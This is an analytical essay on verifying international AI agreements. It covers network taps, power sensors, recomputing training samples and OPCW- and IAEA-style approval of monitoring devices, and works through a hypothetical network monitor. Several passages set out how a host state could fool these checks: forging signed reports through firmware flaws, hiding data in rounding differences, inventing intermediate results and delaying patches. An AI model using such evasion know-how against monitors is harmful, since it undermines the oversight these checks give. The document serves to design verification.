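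A *network tap* records data passing between machines. The inspectorate can use a random sample of this data to check whether the traffic fits the work that the host declared. The best place for a tap is between AI chips, where it would capture almost everything, but these connections carry terabytes of data per second through proprietary hardware that somebody would have to redesign. Connections between servers are slower and easier to tap, but a tap there would miss whatever happened inside a server. Even on these slower connections, at 100 gigabytes per second, a tap that kept everything would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds.

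The host may encrypt the traffic to protect its models from theft, which makes the tap's records unreadable without the keys. The host could share the keys with a secured analysis computer or stop encrypting traffic between the chips, but either choice may weaken its security. Baker and colleagues also describe the analysis as an unsolved problem, because nobody yet has a complete method for showing from such records that a cluster ran only the declared program.

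The second kind of device measures power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. If a data centre draws 10 megawatts for a job that should need 7, the extra power may be going to undeclared work, or the host's engineers may have written inefficient code. These sensors suit rules that still work with a fairly large measurement error. They become less useful as developers learn to train capable models with less computing, because a small undeclared share of a large data centre may then be enough to break the rules.

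Harack and colleagues cite evidence that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a chip, even one that uses confidential computing. Averages over longer periods do not carry the same risk. The host would therefore want a meter that physically cannot take faster readings, or at least a way to confirm that its software never takes them.

Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that are the same for every state to reassure the host. The host could scan every device, take some apart and limit what the devices transmit. To reassure the inspectorate, they suggest tamper-indicating enclosures and suppliers it trusts. These measures resemble those in the warhead work, but on a much larger scale. Accurate monitoring might require a device for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. One device per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

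Harack and colleagues suggest another option for when neither side trusts the other's network equipment. The host, the inspectorate and a third party could each install their own device on the same line. All three devices would compute hashes of the traffic, but only the host's would store the traffic. If the hashes differed, everyone would know that something was wrong, but not necessarily which device was at fault.

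### Recomputing a sample in a shared data centre

A third approach is to check the host's work by repeating part of it. Yonadav Shavit proposed such a scheme for AI training in 2023. Harack and colleagues name it as their main inspiration, but they avoid relying on a feature in his design that chips do not yet have.

The host saves its model at intervals during training and gives the inspectorate a hash of each saved version and of the data used in between. The hashes commit the host to those files without revealing them. Later, the inspectorate picks some intervals at random. The host sends the encrypted files for those intervals to a *mutually verified data centre*, which both sides have inspected and continue to monitor. Computers there check the files against the hashes, repeat the training and compare the results. The inspectorate learns whether the host complied, and the data centre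 deletes the files.

If a training run has 1,000 intervals and the host lied about 50 of them, an inspectorate that repeats 60 intervals has about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one false one, using 6 per cent of the original computing. If the host lied about only one, the chance is 6 per cent. The method therefore works well against a large deception but would usually miss a single false interval, which is probably enough to teach a model something specific from a small amount of forbidden data.

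The results won't match exactly, because AI chips can round numbers or order operations differently from one run to the next. The inspectorate therefore has to allow small differences, and a host might hide information in them. A host might also skip the training and invent intermediate results that pass the comparison. Baker and colleagues describe further tests for this but say it is unclear which will be enough.

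If the shared data centre uses the same chip model as the host, any backdoor in that model will be present there too. Using a different chip model means someone has to convert the host's code. One expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that simulating the host's chip on trusted hardware would be about 10,000 times as expensive.

The two studies differ on who should control the building. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectorate supplies and runs the computers, while the host guards the outside and controls what leaves. Harack and colleagues prefer a neutral site that both sides build and secure together. The first arrangement seems simpler, because each side directly controls what it cares about most. A neutral site would be easier to extend to many states, but they would have to agree on where to put it and what happens to it if one of them leaves the agreement.

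Some questions may need human judgement. Harack and colleagues would let assessors examine selected files inside the building and send out only a yes or no for each question. Unlike a computer's memory, an assessor's can't be erased, so assessors might have to accept limits on their later employment or, in an extreme case, live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues consider such isolation unworkable in most situations, and it would probably deter most good candidates.

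The scheme also cannot fully verify a model that uses the internet while it runs, because data can enter and leave through the outside services it contacts. This is a serious gap for AI agents, which do much of their work through such services.

### Months for a device, years for a system

| Approach | State of readiness in the 2025 studies | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation on existing chips | Available on some leading chips | Doubtful security against a state |
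| New features in AI chips | Several years | Chip makers must cooperate, and new chips must replace old ones |
| Separate monitoring devices | Perhaps several months to design, build and deploy | Unsolved analysis problems, and up to millions of devices |
| A complete system for data centres | A few years of serious effort | Political will, and all of the above |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Possible at short notice | A small, loyal group can keep a secret |

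Harack and colleagues present their estimate of several months as the best case for a focused effort, and they say that the difficulty, cost and time of using network devices on a large scale are still open questions. The estimate seems optimistic for any device that two rival states would have to trust. The IAEA's current surveillance camera took more than five years to develop, even though cameras are familiar technology. A simple power meter might be ready in months, but a network tap that can expose a determined cheat would probably take longer.

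Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect hosts to be able to get around both chip-based and separate devices until researchers make substantial progress. They found little or no work under way on most of the specific problems in early 2025. They count $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of secure hardware designs, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for a broader group. Neither study gives a price for a complete system.

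### What somebody would have to approve

Approving "attestation" as a single device would leave out most of what can go wrong.

| Item | What both sides need to know | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Does it have only the agreed functions? | Designers guard their trade secrets |
| Individual chips | Do they match the design? | A full examination destroys the chip |
| Firmware | What does it do before other software starts? | Nobody can change some of it after manufacture |
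| Keys | Who created them, and does anyone have a copy? | A copied key works exactly like the original |
| Reference values | Do they belong to the software that both sides examined? | The maker usually supplies them |
| Enclosures, taps and sensors | Can anyone open them unnoticed, and what do they record? | There may be millions of them |
| The inspectorate's software | Does it test fairly and reveal only the agreed result? | Some tests must stay secret, or the host could prepare for them |
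| Updates | Which earlier findings still hold? | Delay can leave a known flaw open |

For each layer, Baker and colleagues want the designer to disclose the design, and experts to confirm that the product matches it and search it for flaws. They also want a plan for dealing with any flaws found. Disclosure is the step companies are most likely to resist, because Nvidia and its manufacturers would be showing rivals designs worth billions, although Baker and colleagues note reports that much of this information has already been stolen.

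The inspectorate may not have to trust all of the Linux operating system, which has millions of lines of code and in which researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in recent years. It could rely on a *hypervisor*, a program that keeps other programs on the same machine apart. A hypervisor can have only tens of thousands of lines, so experts could examine one thoroughly and perhaps prove mathematically that parts of it behave as specified.

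Approval would also have to cover repairs. When a chip in a sealed rack fails, a technician has to open the enclosure and replace the chip with one that has a different key. Harack and colleagues expect that an inspector might have to watch. Repairs could be frequent in a large data centre, so the operator would want spare chips that both sides had already checked and sealed.

Software updates are harder still. If researchers find a flaw that lets a host forge reports, the inspectorate will want it fixed immediately, but the host will want time to check that the fix doesn't add a way to steal its models. Until the host accepts the fix, every chip with the old version can still produce a forged report with a valid signature, and the inspectorate has to decide whether to believe reports from those chips.

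## Applying OPCW and IAEA procedures to AI attestation tools

Several groups have drafted international agreements on AI, but they have thought much more about which devices an inspectorate might use than about who would approve the devices.

### What the proposals say about approval

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft an agreement of fifteen articles, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt progress towards AI that far outperforms people. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its Executive Council, and a technical body would do the daily work. Under Article VII, this body would choose and update the methods for checking how data centres use their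 chips, which may include tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and mechanisms inside the chips. Each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

The first nine articles cover the institutions and the checks on training, chips and research. None of them contains a procedure for testing a device, approving a version of it or letting the host examine it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) covers all fifteen articles and doesn't mention such a procedure either.

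Scher and colleagues leave many details of their draft agreement to annexes, and point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to agreements between each state and the IAEA. This is reasonable for a draft, but negotiators would need the annex on equipment early, because each state has 120 days after the agreement enters into force to gather every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities. The OPCW took 417 days to approve a temperature logger that nobody opposed. Until the technical body had devices it could use, it would have to send people to watch the chips or confirm that they were switched off.

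Drafters have borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* took some of its principles from it. An earlier version of the MIRI draft, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets up institutions in *Article III* that look much like the OPCW's: a conference of all members, a council of 15 and a technical secretariat. Under *Article VII* of that version, the secretariat would determine verification methods by the same process as other technical changes. If the council could not agree on a change within 24 hours, a simple majority could adopt it, so eight states could have outvoted the United States or China on a device for its own data centres. The later version gives both countries a veto, so either can now block any device.

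*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), a conference paper, matches 24 of the IAEA's tools to possible equivalents for AI. It discusses three at length: a database of public information, voluntary reports by companies, and inventories of the hardware in data centres. None of these is a measuring device, and the body of the paper doesn't cover how an inspectorate would approve or vet one. Krawec calls for formal standards for verifying AI development, which do not yet exist. A standard for devices would be a sensible one to start with.

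Baker and colleagues want designs that both parties have vetted, but they explicitly do not address which organisations should carry out verification. Harack and colleagues discuss how two sides could check hardware and code together.

The approval procedure therefore still has to be worked out. Everything from here on is original analysis, except where a sentence names a source. The device is hypothetical and its numbers are assumptions.

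### An imaginary network monitor

The monitor is a sealed box on the cable that connects a server to the rest of a data centre. It copies one in every 10,000 packets (the small units in which data travel) and stores the copies in the building, where a secured computer can analyse them. Once a day, it sends the inspectorate a message of up to 1,000 bytes, containing a hash of the stored copies, its firmware version and a report on its condition. It signs the message with a key that never leaves the box. It runs only firmware with an approved signature.

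The link to the inspectorate is one-way, so nobody outside can send the monitor a command. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such devices off the internet partly because a message sent to many of them at once could be used for sabotage.

A company in state A makes the monitors. A data centre in state B has 10,000 of them, one for each server, and each server holds eight AI chips. Forty states belong to the agreement.

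### An OPCW-style list

The member states would first have to approve network monitors as a type of equipment. The secretariat would draft an entry stating what the monitor may copy, store and send. The council would then recommend the entry, and all 40 states would decide whether to approve it. If this went as smoothly as it did for the temperature logger, it would take about 14 months.

The manufacturer would supply test results, and the secretariat would certify and calibrate the monitors. The OPCW's procedures would not require anyone to spend months trying to falsify the monitor's reports. When the monitors arrived, the host could examine them, compare the firmware with the approved copy, and test them without damaging them. It could refuse any monitor that didn't match the entry or lacked its papers, and any model it had asked to see beforehand but had not been shown. Distrust of state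 A would not be a valid reason for refusal.

The OPCW procedure suits portable equipment that inspectors bring with them and take away when they leave. It allows twelve hours to examine the equipment and reach the site, which makes no sense for 10,000 devices that stay in place for years. The OPCW's equipment list also has no category for permanently installed sensors, so a monitor would need additional rules on who may open, repair or move it.

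### IAEA-style vetting

The secretariat would decide on its own. It would set the requirements, try prototypes in a working data centre, and ask specialists from a country other than the developer's to attack the design. Each unit would then run for 90 days before installation. This is the better test of whether a host could cheat.

The host could not veto the type of monitor, but it could refuse installation until it had agreed on terms for the building. With 40 member states, the secretariat might face 40 negotiations, and more if every data centre needed its own agreement. The host could raise concerns during the field trial, but it would have no right to open a monitor.

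The IAEA can take several years to authorise equipment, and Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years. A data centre might therefore replace all its servers before the monitor designed for them is authorised.

### Joint certification

The third procedure is the one proposed for nuclear warheads. The two sides would develop the monitor together, the host would certify a batch, and the inspectorate would take home a random sample to dismantle. Both sides would have to sign the firmware, and the host could refuse anything for any reason until it signed.

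Sampling works better for the monitors than for AI chips because the monitors are cheaper. If someone had altered 10 of the 10,000 monitors, the inspectorate would have to dismantle about 2,600 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the altered ones. That would cost $2.6 million at $1,000 each, compared with about $90 million for a similar test on H100s.

No one has completed this process, so it is unclear how long it takes. Russia's instrument was ready for a demonstration 13 years after the Trilateral Initiative began, though politics caused much of that delay. The method also scales badly. If each of 40 states wanted to certify a monitor with each of the others, there would be 780 pairs. With a common inspectorate, there would be 40, because each state would pair only with the inspectorate.

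### Fourteen months in the life of a chip

| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| OPCW notice before using a new model of a listed type | Usually 30 |
| OPCW comment period for new specifications, before the Council meets | 60 |
| Time that security researchers commonly give a maker before they publish a flaw | 90 |
| Deadline for gathering chips in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 120 |
| OPCW approval of the temperature logger | 417 |
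| Nvidia's announcement of the H100 to its announcement of the next generation, Blackwell | About 730 |
| OPCW revision of its whole list, 2008 to 2010 | 956 |
| IAEA development of its surveillance camera | More than 1,800 |

A new chip generation may make the connections between servers too fast for the monitor. An OPCW-style vote on a new type of monitor would then take more than half of the time before the next generation arrived. The states could avoid most of these votes by not specifying a particular speed in the entry.

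Security flaws are a more pressing problem. At the rate Intel reported for its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024, about 63 flaws would be found in the time it took to approve the temperature logger. A simple monitor should have far fewer, but a single flaw may be enough to compromise it.

### Functions or exact versions

The states could approve the monitor's function or one exact version of its firmware, identified by a hash. Approving a version is more precise, but the approval no longer applies once the firmware is corrected. An approval based on function lasts longer but leaves room for interpretation. For example, the OPCW listed an AirTag as a satellite positioning receiver.

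Suppose the entry allows the monitor to copy "one packet in 10,000". A new version might comply with this but add a maintenance port that lets a technician read the stored packets, which nothing in the entry forbids. The entry therefore needs prohibitions as well as permissions, and measurable limits, such as the number of bytes leaving the box each day.

An agreement should have both kinds of approval because they cover different matters. Governments can judge how much information may leave a data centre, but they have no particular expertise in reviewing firmware. The hash of each version should cover the settings and software libraries as well as the main program. Both sides should also compile the program from its source code, using the same compiler and settings, to check that they get the same hash.

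### A patch that cannot wait

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make the monitor sign false reports and tells the manufacturer. The manufacturer has a fix after 30 days, and the researcher will publish the flaw after 90.

If the fix stays within the approved entry, an OPCW-style secretariat can give 30 days' notice and begin installing it on day 60. If the fix changes the entry, a 60-day comment period ends on day 90, just as the flaw becomes public, and the council still has to meet. If the council meets every four months, hosts might have up to 120 days in which the method for forging a report is public but the monitors cannot lawfully be repaired.

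IAEA-style vetting, which reviews each change beforehand, is slower but safer than sending out a fix directly. The secretariat could send a fix in a day over a two-way link, but the link is one-way to prevent such remote access. Someone would therefore have to visit each monitor. At ten minutes per monitor, ten technicians working eight hours a day would need about three weeks, however quickly the fix was approved.

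Under joint certification, the host could withhold its signature. A host already exploiting the flaw would have a strong incentive to do so, and could truthfully say that its experts needed more time.

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the size of the clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes last 30 days without the Council's approval. The emergency power does not cover verification methods, so it would not allow urgent patches to attestation tools. Adding such patches would be simple, but it would let one official put new firmware into a rival's data centres. The host should at least see the changed lines of source code first. If a fix alters 40 lines, a competent team can study them in a day or two. The emergency power also should not extend to anything that lets the monitor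 collect or send more data.

The alternative is to switch off the servers until the fix is in place. If 80,000 chips were off for 30 days, the host would lose 57.6 million chip-hours, worth about $115 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It would be cheaper to rely for a few weeks on other evidence, such as power readings and more frequent visits, which is a good reason not to depend on the monitor alone.

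### Who may read the source code and the chip design

Both sides have good reason to read the firmware, but anyone who reads it to protect the monitor can also use it to plan an attack, and a host that found a flaw might not report it.

Openness still seems the better policy for a device this simple. Baker and colleagues heard of a hardware security laboratory that does about 90 per cent of its test attacks on open-source systems, because they are much easier to study. Secrecy would discourage many friendly experts from studying the monitor, while a determined state could probably obtain one and take it apart anyway. The manufacturer also has less to lose from openness than Nvidia would, since a monitor built from older parts contains few valuable secrets.

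If the manufacturer refuses to publish the code, the two sides could read and compile it in a guarded room and take out only the hash. This would protect trade secrets but keep outsiders from checking the code for mistakes.

Verifying the chip inside the monitor requires both a published design and evidence that the manufactured chip matches it. Baker and colleagues say that comparing a scanned chip with its design files still needs research, although they expect it to be easier for simple chips.

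The inspectorate's analysis software needs a different rule, because a host that knew all the tests could prepare for them. Harack and colleagues include "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices. For the monitor, this could mean that the host sees the program that runs the tests and the limits on what that program can report, but doesn't learn in advance which packets the inspectorate will examine.

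### A manufacturer that answers to one side

State A could order the manufacturer to add a hidden function, stop selling monitors to state B, or delay a patch. It might not need an order if it secretly owned the company, as the CIA reportedly owned Crypto AG. State B can't remove this risk by questioning the manufacturer, because a dishonest manufacturer would give the same answer as an honest one.

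The two-signature rule prevents the manufacturer from issuing firmware on its own, but it doesn't protect against a function built into the chip or a ban on exports. To address those risks, the agreement would need a second manufacturer in another jurisdiction, working from the same published design. Each manufacturer would have to be able to supply the whole market if the other stopped. The inspectorate could also keep a stock of spares, and states could promise to let monitors cross borders. Scher and colleagues already propose a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips between members, which could be extended to monitors.

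Inspectors could also visit the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes human inspectors, cameras and staff interviews as ways to check that chip factories build in the agreed measures. According to one of Baker and colleagues' interviewees, many people in the company would normally notice a change to an existing chip's design, because of approvals, paper trails and physical tests. That makes a secret change riskier, but it is less reassuring if a hidden function was in the design from the beginning, or if the law forbids employees to talk.

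The same problem is larger when the verification hardware is part of the AI chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes an agreement, ideally among all states able to make such chips, under which each state would add verification features to a significant share of its data-centre chips. Each of these states could then trust its own factories, but states without factories would have to choose whose chips to trust.

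### Laboratories and their certificates

An independent laboratory could test the monitor for all parties if all of them accepted the laboratory. The certificate system in the IAEA's 2001 plan left out China and Russia. An AI inspectorate could avoid this by using at least two laboratories, one chosen by each of the main rivals, and publishing their reports without details that would help an attacker.

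Two laboratories would also find more flaws than one. If each had a 60 per cent chance of noticing a given flaw, and their methods differed enough to make their misses independent, the chance that both missed it would be 16 per cent. If they followed the same checklist, that chance might be close to 40 per cent.

A security certificate doesn't prove that a device is secure. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who in 2020 used a laptop to break an Intel security module with a high security certification. They also report that few companies pay outsiders more than $100,000 for discovering even a critical hardware flaw. Being able to forge reports might be worth far more than that to a state, so the inspectorate should be ready to pay more. The inspectorate could also test laboratories by planting a few flaws in sample monitors and seeing how many each one found.

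### Withdrawing approval, and the data already collected

An OPCW inspection can continue without an excluded instrument, but removing 10,000 monitors from a data centre would leave it unmonitored. A host that knew of a flaw could keep it secret until it wanted to avoid monitoring, then disclose it and demand that the inspectorate withdraw the monitors. The inspectorate might be tempted to play down a real flaw to avoid an embarrassing gap in monitoring.

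The draft by Scher and colleagues requires chips to be switched off, and kept off under continuous checks, if the technical body finds that its methods no longer give enough assurance. The host then gains nothing by discrediting the monitor. But each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the first two members are the states with the most advanced AI. The draft therefore appears to let the United States or China veto the shutdown of its own data centres. A better rule would bar a host from voting on its own case.

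Withdrawal could also harm an innocent host, because a competitor could shut down the host's business by falsely claiming that the monitor had a flaw. Anyone who reports a flaw should therefore have to demonstrate it on a spare monitor, with both sides watching.

The inspectorate should not treat all the reports that the monitor signed before anyone found the flaw the same way. If the flaw let the host forge reports, clean reports lose much of their value. Suppose the inspectorate put the chance of a secret training run at 5 per cent, and a host with such a run had a 2 per cent chance of getting past sound monitors. Clean reports would lower that estimate to about 0.1 per cent. If the flaw raised the host's chance of getting past the monitors to 50 per cent, the same reports would lower the estimate only to about 2.6 per cent.

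If a flaw in the monitor let the host forge reports, those showing a violation would keep their value, because a host has no reason to forge evidence against itself. If the flaw instead let the inspectorate or a third state forge reports, those showing no violation would still be credible, but an accusation based on the monitor alone would not.

A flaw introduced in version 3 doesn't affect reports from version 2. Because the inspectorate receives hashes of the packets daily, a host that learned of the flaw in June can't replace packets from March undetected. The host could have cheated in March only if it already knew of the flaw then. For any months still in doubt, the inspectorate could repeat some of the host's declared work or go back to the power records. An agreement should set the rules for reassessing past reports in advance, since after an accusation each side will favour the rule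 that helps it.

### Who should have the last word

A great advantage of member-state approval is that the host has already consented. A government that helped write the monitor's entry cannot easily claim later that inspectors have brought a spying device, and small states have a say in equipment they could not develop themselves. But a few states can hold up a device without explaining what is wrong with it, as happened at the OPCW from 1999. Majority voting would solve this, but the two states whose chips matter most would probably not join an agreement that let others outvote them on access to their data centres. It would be more practical for states to vote rarely, and only on questions that governments are competent to decide.

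One argument for leaving approval to the secretariat's discretion is that the IAEA tests equipment against cheating better than the OPCW's procedure does. A secretariat can also act quickly and keep an unrepaired flaw confidential. But a host learns very little from the secretariat's authorisation about whether a device has hidden functions, especially if the reviewers come from programmes run by rival governments. The secretariat could address much of this problem by publishing the design and letting hosts dismantle samples, though hosts would still depend on it to take their findings seriously.

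Joint certification suits the United States and China best, since neither has to rely on anyone else's assurances. It is the only one of the three options that gives both sides equal access to the design from the beginning. Its weakness is that the veto applies to every patch, so a cheating host could use it to preserve a flaw. An agreement could discourage such vetoes by requiring the host to switch off the affected servers while it refuses to sign, but this would work only if the host complied.

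### A layered design

These arguments suggest dividing the decision. The states would approve the monitor's functions and limits, a panel of experts would approve each version, and the host would have a limited right to examine monitors and object.

The panel might have nine members, three nominated by each of the two leading powers and three by the other states. To be approved, a version would need six votes, including at least one from each group of nominees. No single expert could block a version, and neither power could force one on the other.

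| Decision | Who takes it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A new function, or a higher limit | All member states | One year |
| A new version within the limits | The panel | 30 days |
| An urgent fix | The panel, for 30 days at first | 3 days |
| An objection to a version or to particular monitors | The host, then the panel | 14 days to object, 10 to decide |

The host could object on three grounds: that a monitor exceeds a limit, that it doesn't match the approved version, or that it endangers the site. While the panel considered the objection, either inspectors would watch the affected servers in person or the host would switch the servers off. The losing side would pay for whichever measure was used. The host could raise each objection to a version only once, so it could not repeat the objection for each of the 10,000 monitors.

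The forged-report flaw would be a fair test. The panel receives the fix on day 30, when the host's experts also see the changed lines. The panel approves it provisionally by day 33, and technicians finish installing it around day 54, more than a month before the researcher publishes. If the fix also made the monitor copy one packet in 1,000, that part would exceed the limit, and the panel would have to send it to the states and approve the rest.

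Under this system, the AirTag would not pass as an ordinary new model. It would have to go back to the states, because it transmits and the entry would forbid transmission. A weakness like the one reported in Crypto AG's machines would be more likely to be found, since experts from rival countries would read the design, though they could still miss it.

### Where the layers could fail

Under this division, somebody has to decide whether a change stays within the limits. If the panel decides, it may gradually stretch the limits, as the OPCW's Secretariat has with some of its categories. If any member can refer a change to the states, one power can delay every patch by a year. Requiring three members to agree to a referral doesn't help much, because each power nominates three. If these experts take instructions from their governments, they would recreate the veto that the panel was supposed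 to avoid.

A data limit that looks strict for one monitor may also be too loose for a whole site. If each monitor can send 1,000 bytes a day, 10,000 monitors can send 10 megabytes a day, or 3.65 gigabytes a year. At that rate, stealing a large model's files would take 137 years if they total 500 gigabytes, but stealing 30 megabytes of secret training code would take three days. The states would have to set a limit for the whole site and let the host measure the total.

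A limit can also become too strict. Developers may find ways to train models with less traffic between servers, so that a sample of one packet in 10,000 no longer reveals anything useful. The states would then need to raise the limit, and those with something to hide would have a plausible privacy argument for voting against the change. MIRI's draft has a review conference every three years, but new chip generations arrive more often than that.

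Small states might gain little from their right to examine the monitor, because they have few people who could find a hidden function. They could share a laboratory, or rely on examinations by two rivals. Relying on rivals gives some protection against spying by either one, but none against a weakness that both found and kept secret to use against others.

The most serious doubt concerns the fallback, because every deadline in the design relies on the threat that unmonitored servers will have to stop. A commercial data centre could probably accept a shutdown of a few weeks, but a government whose hospitals, banks or air defences ran on those servers would look for an exemption. Scher and colleagues already allow foreign inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites. If the largest hosts expect to keep running whatever happens, they can object to each patch at little risk to themselves,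 and the inspectorate will have to choose between a monitor it knows to be flawed and no monitor.
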